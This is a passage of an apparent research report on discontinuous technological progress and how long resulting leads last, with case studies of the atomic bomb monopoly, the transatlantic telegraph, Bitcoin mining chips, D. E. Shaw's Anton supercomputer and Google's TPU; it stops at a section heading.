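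Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers sought out trends that might have jumped. They call their result a loose upper bound, since they covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps. On average, large and robust jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Christiano guessed about 10% for algorithms, and the survey gives little reason to think he was far off.

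### Where the jumps occurred

The jumps were very unevenly distributed across types of metric.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A product's overall performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
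| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

In 1918 the Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Height was a feature of the gun, meaning something desirable that was not its main purpose. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it reached this height by accepting a small payload, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. Earlier engineers might have been able to build such a gun but had no reason to. Measures closer to what users wanted rose much more smoothly, though six trends are a small sample.

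Some sudden jumps happened when a technology that had been improving gradually became able to do a new task. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop Atlantic flight in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. The first intercontinental missile was also bound to break the speed record for crossing an ocean by a wide margin, because a rocket that coasts most of the way across has to travel at thousands of miles an hour. Grace points out that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this.

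Neither of the survey's two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and the contest had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable departure was in 2008, when the rating was four years ahead of the trend. Two trends are not much evidence about AI. The absence of ten-year jumps also doesn't rule out commercially important leads, since a company whose program was four years ahead of its rivals would be very hard to beat.

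### A base rate for ordinary technologies

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the survey's selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia entry, and thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large and robust jump. That gave a base rate of four in 50, which he rounded to 10%. For a technology that jumps at all, he put the chance in any one year at about 1%. He raised the overall figure to 30% for AI, based on personal judgement rather than a calculation.

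An AI Impacts researcher compared the list with the survey. Eight technologies appeared in both, and Sempere had rated seven of them as big jumps. The survey had found large and robust jumps in three, so his guess of one third was reasonable, if slightly low. The researcher was more concerned that some entries, such as robotics, covered whole fields. A field with many technologies is likely to have a jump somewhere, even if each technology rarely jumps. Sempere then split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each, which weakens the objection but doesn't settle it.

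Another critic objected to treating a jump in spending as a jump in technology. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might be a discontinuity. It had ten times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the largest model a few months earlier. The critic replied that OpenAI had paid for a bigger model and got roughly the improvement it had expected based on earlier models. Outsiders can watch budgets, so they have some chance of anticipating such a jump. The critic also calculated that a secret AI project costing $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time, would have put its owner slightly less than four years ahead, because AI spending was already growing so fast.

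A third commenter pointed out that spending had caused several of the jumps in the AI Impacts survey too. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A lead that comes from spending is just as real to a rival as one that comes from a discovery. But a rival with enough money can match a budget, while it may have no way to reproduce an idea it does not understand.

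### Jumps and leads

Both studies recorded when a technology jumped, but not who controlled it afterwards or for how long. The ten events in the survey suggest that the size of a jump is a poor predictor of how long the lead lasts. The superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in working temperature, but by 1988 related materials had raised the record from just over 90 kelvin to about 125. The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, tested in August 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, but the United States began launching its own Atlas missile that same year.

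The Great Eastern's owners had a much longer lead but gained little from it. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for 40 years. But the owners never filled its holds, and they sold it after years of losses. The size of the jump is also doubtful. It represented about 400 years of progress if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years on the accelerating curve that fits the earlier data better.

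### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb gave one country sole possession of a very powerful technology. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half the energy of TNT per kilogram to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

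Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in value for money. In 2014 dollars, each early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 to produce per ton of TNT it replaced, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak. The production cost comes from a remark by the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, and the TNT price dates from 1920 and leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Cost per ton also doesn't measure much of the military value. A commenter on the online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* observed that a single aircraft could do in one mission what had previously taken a whole bombing campaign.

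The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates it from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union closed a gap equal to 7,000 years of progress on the old trend in that time because it only had to build something the Americans had shown to be possible.

Published information helped the Soviet scientists a great deal, as Gordin explained in a talk to the Carnegie Council (2010). On 12 August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. Its censors let through anything a well-equipped laboratory could have worked out within one or two years. Soviet spies supplied about 1,000 more pages, including the crucial fact that a plutonium bomb has to be imploded, with ordinary explosives squeezing the metal from all sides.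 Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a book by historian David Holloway, puts the likely date of a Soviet bomb without spying at 1951 or 1952. Espionage therefore shortened the monopoly by roughly two or three years.

A shortage of uranium held the Soviet bomb project back more than secrecy did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. But few people had looked for the metal before the war, and in 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. It also put more labour into the project than most governments could have diverted from a country in ruins. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the project employed more than 600,000 people by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

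American leaders did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Estimates ranged from two years to forever. Groves told the Senate in late 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought a Soviet test was most likely in mid-1953 and possible by mid-1950 at the earliest. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how little uranium was left for anyone else, but he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the civilian economy.

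### What the monopoly achieved

For most of those four years, the United States had few bombs to use. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The stockpile reached 170 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had told Moscow how small the stockpile was. Holloway considers it far too small to have seriously threatened a country as large as the Soviet Union.

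The bomb also won few concessions. Some Western officials hoped it would be a "master card" in talks over Eastern Europe, but Holloway found that the United States never worked out a clear strategy for using it that way. Stalin expected threats and decided to show that he could not be intimidated. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with "weak nerves", and he blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. The historians Craig and Radchenko argue that Hiroshima hardened Soviet policy in the short term, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

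The monopoly had some effects. Japan surrendered within days of the two atomic attacks, although the Soviet Union had also declared war on it that week. The monopoly may also have restrained Stalin. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, even though he had just exploded his only bomb. Gordin thinks the test was a major motive for the invasion, though he notes that this is uncertain without the North Korean archives. If he is right, the monopoly had been deterring some aggression. Holloway, however, thinks Stalin wanted to avoid a major war in the late 1940s anyway.

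People still dispute whether the United States could have used its nuclear lead to dominate the world. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. In the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, some commenters thought the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it, perhaps because killing millions of people without provocation was politically unacceptable. Others replied that its slow bombers were vulnerable to the new jet fighters, and that the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response.

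The stockpile figures support the sceptics up to 1948, but less so in 1949 and 1950. The United States had lost its monopoly by then, but it had hundreds of bombs while the Soviet Union had very few, and the gap was larger than ever. The United States knew how to make a bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and it spent most of that time producing enough bombs to matter.

### The transatlantic telegraph

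Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took more than a week. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the first cable increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at past rates would have, and a second cable in 1866 produced a jump equal to 1,335 years of progress.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable barely worked. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten. Grace calculates that at the Queen's rate, a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words. An engineer then raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and ruined the insulation. The cable failed after a few weeks and about 400 messages, and for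 the next eight years messages went by ship again.

The Great Eastern finally proved useful when it laid the 1866 cable, which lasted. The American businessman Cyrus Field had led all five attempts, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast communication forward by years. But this did not give him or his country a lasting lead in communication, because the cable carried messages in both directions and its owners sold the service. Any London merchant who paid the fee could get news from New York within hours.

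The jump disappears on a broader measure, as it does with the bomb. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) measures performance as the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since found errors in that analysis but thinks they probably do not affect the conclusion.

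Some users may still have gained more than others. Two months after the cable opened, an article in The Nation, republished as *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power*, predicted that large companies would dominate business. If that was right, the cable favoured big firms over small ones, but the big firms all used the same cable.

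## Chips built for a single task: Bitcoin miners and the Anton supercomputer

A chip designed for a single task can be 10 to 1,000 times better at it than a general-purpose processor, and its owner gets the full advantage from the first day of use. How long the advantage lasts varies widely. Bitcoin mining chips put their first owners far ahead in early 2013, but most of that lead had gone by the summer. Anton, a supercomputer that the private company D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate molecules, started work in 2008, and its latest successor was still about a hundred times faster at this than any general-purpose machine in 2021.

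### Where the speed comes from

A general-purpose processor has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it and decide when to run it before doing any arithmetic. *Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), a set of reading notes on a paper about chip design, attributes much of an ordinary processor's energy use and chip area to this work, which specialisation largely eliminates. In a Bitcoin chip, the wiring fixes the order of the steps. Bitcoin miners repeat one calculation, called a hash, billions of times. Each hash takes a few thousand basic operations, and one of the first Bitcoin chips completed a whole hash at every tick of its clock.

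A specialised chip can also be built with only the numerical precision its task requires. Shaw, Dror and colleagues (2009), in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, explain that every quantity in their simulations stays within known limits, so they could use fixed-point numbers, which are simpler than the floating-point numbers in most scientific computing. A 32-bit fixed-point adder has about a tenth of the area and a quarter of the delay of a floating-point one. Anton's designers also set the precision of each circuit separately, from 8 bits for a rough distance check to 86 bits for certain running totals.

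Reading data from memory on the chip takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading it from a separate memory chip, so a designer who knows which data the task needs can save a lot of energy by storing it near the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each computing unit in Anton had its own small, fast memory, and the designers scheduled transfers so that data arrived just when the unit needed it.

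These savings apply only to the part of the job that the special circuits handle. Shaw and colleagues found that an ordinary processor spent 64% of its time in a typical simulation calculating forces between nearby atoms. Anton's dedicated circuits did this part more than a hundred times faster. But if the other 36% of the work had taken as long as before, the whole simulation could have run at most 2.8 times faster.

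The designers therefore changed the method to suit the chip. These simulations have settings that shift work from a calculation on a grid to the forces between nearby atoms. Shifting the work made the simulation almost twice as slow on an ordinary processor but more than twice as fast on Anton. After this and similar changes, Anton's programmable circuits had to handle only tasks that take up 4% of an ordinary processor's time. The links between chips later became a bottleneck too. According to *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022), communication between chips has improved more slowly than computation within them, so the company had to design a special network.

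### Why most of the gain comes once

After a designer has removed everything the task does not need, there is little left to remove. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tested how much specialised chips keep improving through better design, as opposed to better manufacturing. They defined a chip's specialisation return as

specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from better transistors alone

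They estimated the fraction's denominator from datasheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs, which show how much a chip should improve when a newer manufacturing process supplies more and faster transistors. They then compared generations of specialised chips.

| Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Part due to better design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs (per unit of chip area) | 510 times | 1.7 times |
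| Video decoders | up to 64 times | none for the fastest chips |
| GPUs drawing game graphics | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet | about 24 times | up to 6 times |

Better transistors accounted for a 307-fold gain out of the 510-fold total for Bitcoin ASICs, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 from specialisation. The large gain from specialisation had come earlier, when miners first moved to ASICs. The weakest ASIC in the study already computed roughly 1,000 times as many hashes per unit of area as an ordinary processor, the AMD Athlon 64. Gains from specialisation had not yet levelled off for neural networks such as AlexNet, because researchers were still finding better ways to run them, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected that they would.

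The split between design and manufacturing is only approximate. Makers of specialised chips do not always publish transistor counts, so some counts in the study are estimates based on chip area. The study also attributes the gain to manufacturing when extra transistors let a chip do more work in parallel, though the chip needs a suitable design to use them.

Still, the pattern limits how long a lead from specialisation can last. A rival that builds its own specialised chip gets the same one-time gain. After that, both depend mainly on newer manufacturing processes for further gains, and chip factories normally sell these to any customer who can pay.

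### When a special chip is worth building

The cost of designing a chip is the same whether the factory makes a hundred or a million. For most of computing history, this favoured general-purpose processors. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) describes a cycle in which sales paid for better and cheaper processors, which attracted more buyers, whose purchases paid for further improvements. Few special chips could keep up. If general-purpose processors double in speed every two years, a special chip that starts out twice as fast stays ahead for only two years, which may be little longer than it took to design.

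When general processors improve more slowly, a special chip has longer to earn back its cost. The online discussion *Specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips* quotes a passage from their work on how large a speed-up is needed to justify a special chip. For an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, the speed-up had to be 100-fold in 2000–2004 but only twofold in 2008–2013.

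Thompson and Spanuth (2021) expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" of applications that must rely on general processors, which are improving more slowly. This gap is between applications, so it gives one company a lead over another only if the other lacks access to the specialised chip. Cheaper specialisation also makes it easier for a second company to follow the first.

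### Bitcoin's first mining chips

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments to the record. To win, a miner has to find a number that, when put through a scrambling function with the rest of the block, gives a result below a set target. Miners try one number after another, and each attempt is one hash. In 2013, the winner of each block received 25 new bitcoins.

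The system regularly adjusts the target so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however fast the miners are. Faster machines therefore don't increase the total payout, which was about 3,600 bitcoins a day in 2013. A miner's earnings depend on its share of the network's hash rate, the number of hashes all the miners compute each second. A better chip is very profitable while few people have it, and much less so once everyone does.

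The computer scientist Michael Taylor traced the development of the hardware in two papers. Miners began with ordinary processors and moved to GPUs in late 2010. From mid-2011 some used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Taylor's *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (2013) describes how early enthusiasts organised and paid for a new industry whose machines were orders of magnitude better than anything Intel or Nvidia could supply. Taylor (2017) gives the specifications behind most of the table below, and the figure for 2026 comes from MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware history*.

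| Hardware | Period | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 GPU | before ASICs | about 300 |
| Board with four FPGAs | from 2011 | 45 |
| ASICMINER's first chip | early 2013 | 7.6 |
| BitFury's first ASIC | mid-2013 | 0.8 |
| BitFury's later ASIC | by 2017 | 0.07 |
| Bitmain's best miner | 2026 | 0.009 |

The first ASICs used about a fortieth as much energy per hash as a good GPU, even though they were made with a manufacturing process several generations older. AI chips improve in computing per watt by 40% a year, and at that rate a 40-fold gain would take about 11 years. The first ASICs were only six times as efficient as FPGAs, a gain that would take about five years. This fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse version usually comes first, although few miners used FPGAs because they cost more than GPUs for the same hash rate.

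The energy used per hash has fallen by a factor of about 830 since the first ASICs. (MiningBoard gives 827,000 because it overstates the 2013 figure a thousandfold.) Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that even under favourable assumptions miners would need at least about 0.012 joules per billion hashes, but the best miner of 2026 uses less than that. They assumed that manufacturing would stop improving at the 5-nanometre process, and factories have since moved beyond it.

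### The race to deliver

Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that had successfully sold FPGA miners, was the first to announce an ASIC. It began taking orders in June 2012, promising machines that would earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs. The announcement brought in competitors. Two small Chinese groups, Avalon and ASICMINER, said they were competing partly to stop Butterfly Labs from gaining a monopoly.

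The makers of Bitcoin mining chips needed surprisingly little money. In *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, the blogger mrb (2013) collected estimates of what it cost to produce a first small batch, from about $150,000 with the oldest suitable manufacturing process to about $500,000 with the one Butterfly Labs chose. Avalon, which was essentially two people, paid for its design by selling 300 machines in advance at $1,300 each (mrb, 2013). ASICMINER raised roughly $160,000 by selling shares online. At the exchange rate of late January 2013, the whole Bitcoin network earned about $70,000 a day, so a few days of its income would have paid for a first batch of chips.

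Avalon shipped its machines in the second half of January 2013, and the first customer had one running by 30 January. That machine earned at least 11 bitcoins on its first day, worth about $210, and paid for itself in nine days. ASICMINER had its own machines mining by 14 February. Avalon therefore led its nearest rival by only about two weeks, even though its technology had a 40-fold advantage over the GPUs that most miners still used.

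Butterfly Labs finished well behind both. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, so the company had to redesign its machines, and it took nearly a year to clear its order backlog. A fourth company, bASIC, shut down and began refunding its customers.

### How fast the advantage faded

Avalon's first 300 machines could compute 18 trillion hashes a second, about 80% of the entire network's rate when they shipped, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Avalon Ships Bitcoin's First Consumer ASICs* (2013). If nothing else had joined, they would have made up about 44% of the network once they were running. But Avalon had sold them, so that share was divided among its customers. The company's founder, Yifu Guo, told the magazine he disliked having a monopoly and had expected two competitors to ship first.

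ASICMINER, by contrast, kept its first machines and mined for its shareholders. Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013) reported that the company planned to start at 12 trillion hashes a second and had already ordered hardware for another 50 trillion. The whole network was then running at about 25 trillion. *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up* (2013), by Aahzmundus, an investor who followed the company, estimated its hash rate at between 29 and 40 trillion a second in three weeks of July. That was more than the whole network's rate in January, but only 13 to 19% of the total by July. Added to January's network, 40 trillion would have been about 64% of the total, and a miner with a majority could have controlled which payments entered the record.

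Those July estimates imply that the network had reached about 230 trillion hashes a second by the middle of the month. It had grown tenfold in six months, or more than a hundredfold a year. One of Avalon's original machines would by then have earned about one bitcoin a day, a tenth of its initial income. The fall was smaller in dollars because the price of bitcoins rose, which kept old machines profitable for a while. BitFury had also brought out a chip that used about a tenth of the energy of the first ASICs. The early owners had lost their technical advantage within about six months.

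Growth slowed but remained very rapid. In June 2014, the network's power was doubling every three months, according to Ethereum Blog (2014). Taylor calculated that, at the average growth rate from 2009 to 2017, a mining machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and 25% in the next three. A three-month delivery delay could therefore cost a customer more than half of the expected return.

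More than 37 groups had tried to build mining ASICs by 2017. Two later entrants, the American start-ups HashFast and CoinTerra, brought out chips made on a newer manufacturing process than BitFury's, but BitFury had already deployed huge numbers of its own chips, which were also more energy-efficient. Both start-ups went out of business. The surviving companies increasingly ran their own data centres as well as designing chips, partly because a chip starts earning sooner if its maker doesn't have to package it and ship it to a customer.

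A short lead could still be very profitable. ASICMINER's share price, measured in bitcoins, rose 40-fold between the 2012 sale and October 2013, even as the company's share of the network shrank. But the company could not stay ahead despite its profits. It struggled to expand its data centre fast enough and began selling its hardware, which added to the competition.

### Anton's hundredfold lead

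Anton runs molecular dynamics simulations, which predict how a protein or other molecule moves by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly, and repeating. Many important biological events, including the folding of some proteins, take microseconds or milliseconds. Each simulation step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps.

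The steps have to run in order because each starts from the positions the last one produced. A laboratory can add processors to share the work within a step, but the processors then spend more of their time exchanging data. A message between machines in an ordinary computer cluster took several microseconds. Anton could send one in tens of nanoseconds, and it finished an entire step for a medium-sized protein in about 13 microseconds.

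The standard test was to simulate a protein called DHFR in water, a system of 23,558 atoms. A 512-chip Anton simulated 16.4 microseconds of its motion per day. The best result on general-purpose hardware was 0.471 microseconds per day, which Shaw's own group had achieved on a 512-machine cluster with most of the processor cores idle. Other researchers usually settled for about 0.1 microseconds per day because they could not justify using a cluster so wastefully. Anton was therefore about 35 times as fast as the best general-purpose result and more than 160 times as fast as what other researchers usually achieved. The company's claim of "two orders of magnitude" uses the second comparison.

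In November 2009, Shaw and colleagues reported using Anton to simulate a small protein called BPTI for 1,031 microseconds, just over a millisecond. The longest earlier simulation of a protein at this level of detail covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. Anton simulated 9.8 microseconds a day, so it covered a hundred times as much simulated time in about the same number of months. A cluster running at the usual speed would have needed around 28 years. The full biological results came out in 2010.

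D. E. Shaw Research then built two more generations of Anton. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes the chips in detail, and the company's conference papers compare the machines with their rivals.

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Manufacturing process | 90 nm | 40 nm | 7 nm |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 31.8 billion |
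| Speed relative to the best general machine | 35 times (2009) | 180 times (2014) | over 100 times (2021) |

*Anton 2* (2014) reports a speed of 85 microseconds a day on the same DHFR test. If this was 180 times the general-purpose record, the record was still 0.47 microseconds a day, the same as in 2009. Either general-purpose machines had not improved on this test in five years, or nobody had published a faster run. Adding processors does little to speed up the simulation of a small molecule, so the trend in computing per dollar is a poor guide to how quickly others could have caught up.

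Anton 3 was about ten times faster than Anton 2 (Shaw and Moraes 2021, *Anton 3*). The day after the first chips arrived, one of them, running at less than a tenth of its full clock speed, simulated a protein faster than Anton 2. Even so, the later gains fit Fuchs and Wentzlaff's pattern. Transistors per chip rose tenfold and then sixteenfold, while speed rose at most about tenfold with each new machine. The company kept its lead by moving its design to newer manufacturing processes and removing bottlenecks, but general-purpose chips were getting the newer processes too.

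### What Anton gave its owner

For more than a decade, D. E. Shaw Research could simulate molecular events that nobody else could. The BPTI run showed behaviour that shorter simulations had missed and helped explain earlier laboratory data. Another run followed a viral protein for 236 microseconds as it unfolded and refolded. These long runs also let the company test the formulas scientists use to estimate forces between atoms.

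Outside researchers had more limited access. The company lent machines to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center from 2010, free of charge for non-commercial research, but they arrived late and at least one was much smaller than the company's own. ACCESS's *PSC Anton 2 Special-Purpose Supercomputer for Molecular Dynamics* describes a 128-chip machine that replaced Anton 1 there in 2016. The company had been running a 512-chip version since at least 2014. In September 2024, Anton 3 was about to arrive at the center (Madrid, 2024), almost four years after the company received its first Anton 3 chips. The company therefore had each generation largely to itself for at least two years.

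The financial return is harder to see. The Next Platform's *Anton Sequel Makes Stronger Case for Custom Supercomputing* described the business model as puzzling and reported only one known Anton outside the company's laboratory. Jani (2021), in *Anton 3 Cracks Molecular Dynamics*, reported that customers could rent time on the first two generations or buy a system. David Shaw had made a fortune from a hedge fund before building these machines, which helps explain how a project with so few customers could last for two decades.

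Anton's usefulness depended on the accuracy of its formulas for the forces between atoms as well as on its speed, and in 2009 Shaw and colleagues did not yet know whether the usual formulas would stay accurate over a millisecond of simulated time. The first Anton also ran more slowly for larger molecules, simulating 5.5 microseconds a day for a system of about 117,000 atoms. And some users only wanted to know a protein's final shape, which DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold could later predict without simulating the folding.

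### Why one lead lasted and the other did not

Bitcoin mining chips were easy to copy. The calculation is simple and public, miners had already shared open-source FPGA designs, and the first ASICs were loosely based on them. A competent design also left little room for improvement. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, describes mining as a "confined" problem because the function never changes and has few sensible layouts. The main improvement to the method itself was a one-time saving of about 20%.

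Anton was much harder to match. Its designers had to develop the chip, the network and new simulation methods together, and the hardware team for Anton 3 alone had about 40 people. The company published detailed descriptions of the architecture and the methods, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. A rival could have used the descriptions to start a similar project but would still have needed years of skilled work.

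A rival to Anton would also have needed a reason to spend the money. Bitcoin paid anyone with a faster machine immediately, with no need to find a customer, and dozens of groups responded. Very few laboratories could pay for a supercomputer that only simulates molecules. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, a market that small cannot support one special design, let alone two competing ones. Anton's lead probably lasted partly because so few others wanted to build the same thing. But the two cases differ in both difficulty and reward, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

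Rivals could also take more away from a Bitcoin miner than from Anton's owner. Each new mining chip reduced the income of every existing one, because the total payout was fixed. A protein simulation is just as informative if someone else can run it too, though being first still matters for a discovery or a patent.

Finally, both technologies began on old manufacturing processes, so moving to newer ones was an obvious way to improve them. In Bitcoin mining, competitors did this first, and BitFury overtook the pioneers within months by combining a newer process with a better design. With Anton, the company that already had the lead built the next two machines to use newer processes.

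## Google's Tensor Processing Unit, 2015 to 2026

Google built its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) because general-purpose chips were too slow at one kind of calculation it needed in bulk. D. E. Shaw Research had built Anton for much the same reason, but few other laboratories needed Anton's kind of calculation, while nearly every large technology company came to need the TPU's. Google kept the chip to itself for about three years and then began renting it out. It now sells TPUs to companies whose AI models compete with its own.

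Jouppi, Young and colleagues explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that Google had considered special chips since 2006. At first it didn't need them, because spare capacity in its data centres could run the few suitable programs almost for free. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It set a target of ten times better value than GPUs, and its engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. That chip did only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

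### How the chip works

Most of the work in each layer of a neural network is computing weighted sums. To get one output, the chip multiplies each of the layer's inputs by a weight (a number set in training) and adds up the products. The first TPU did this on a 256 by 256 grid of small circuits, each able to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total.

Before the calculation starts, the chip loads one weight into each circuit, where it stays. The inputs then enter at the left edge and move across the grid. Each circuit multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to the total arriving from the circuit above, and passes the new total down. If a column held just three weights, 2, 3 and −1, and received the inputs 5, 1 and 4, its running total would be 10, then 13, then 9, which would be the output. A full column adds 256 products this way, and all 256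 columns work at the same time.

Engineers call this design a systolic array. It saves energy because running totals pass directly between neighbouring circuits, which avoids reading them from a large memory, and such reads take much more power than arithmetic. The grid has 65,536 circuits, and each can do one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, so the chip's peak speed is about 92 trillion operations a second. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip's area.

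The grid is efficient only when it is full. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a calculation 128 numbers wide, which can use at most half of a 256-wide grid. GPUs process smaller blocks, so they waste much less of their capacity. The first TPU also spent much of its time waiting for data. Slow memory limited four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested, and the average speed was only 23% of the peak.

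### The 2017 comparison

The six programs came from Google's services and represented 95% of the inference in its data centres. The two simplest networks made up 61% of the TPU's use, and two that process sequences, such as sentences for translation, made up 29%. The other two were of a type common in image recognition, and one came from AlphaGo. The paper compared the TPU with two chips Google was using in 2015, Intel's Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU.

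The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU, when programs were weighted by how much Google used them. Its speed ranged from 60 times the GPU's on one program to the same as the GPU's on another. Raw performance per chip has recently grown by a factor of 1.6 a year, and at that rate a 15-fold gain takes about six years.

Google cared more about performance per watt, which it used as a stand-in for cost because it would not publish the prices it paid. The table converts those ratios into years at the trend of 40% a year. The last row is calculated from the peak speeds and power ratings of the TPU and the P40, a newer Nvidia GPU that the paper mentions but does not test.

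| The TPU compared with | Ratio of performance per watt | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell, counting only the power the TPU adds | 41 to 83 | 11 to 13 |
| The same, if Haswell also used 8-bit numbers | 12 to 24 | 7 to 9 |
| Nvidia K80, counting only the power each accelerator adds | 25 to 29 | about 10 |
| Nvidia K80, counting the whole server | 14 to 16 | about 8 |
| Nvidia P40, at peak speed | 6.5 | 5 to 6 |

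These conversions are rough because the 40% trend describes peak arithmetic, while most of the ratios describe useful work. The TPU's lead could be from five to 13 years, depending on the comparison. The first Haswell comparison passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Among the comparisons with GPUs, only the K80 figure that leaves out the rest of the server comes close.

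The time limit on answers widened the TPU's lead over the K80 GPU. The developers of the most heavily used program required 99% of responses to arrive within seven milliseconds. The K80 could meet this only by processing requests in small groups, which held it to 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU therefore answered 16.7 times as many requests as the K80 within the limit, whereas the ratio would have been 7.7 without it.

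The P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the K80's 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations. The TPU's advantage in peak speed had therefore fallen from 33-fold to twofold within about two years of its deployment, partly because Nvidia had moved to a newer manufacturing process. Jouppi and colleagues object that the P40 was not on sale in early 2015, and that nobody knew how much of its peak speed it could deliver within Google's time limits. They add that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. These are good reasons to judge the 2015 design against the K80, but the P40 is more relevant to how quickly a rival could respond.

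### From private chip to product

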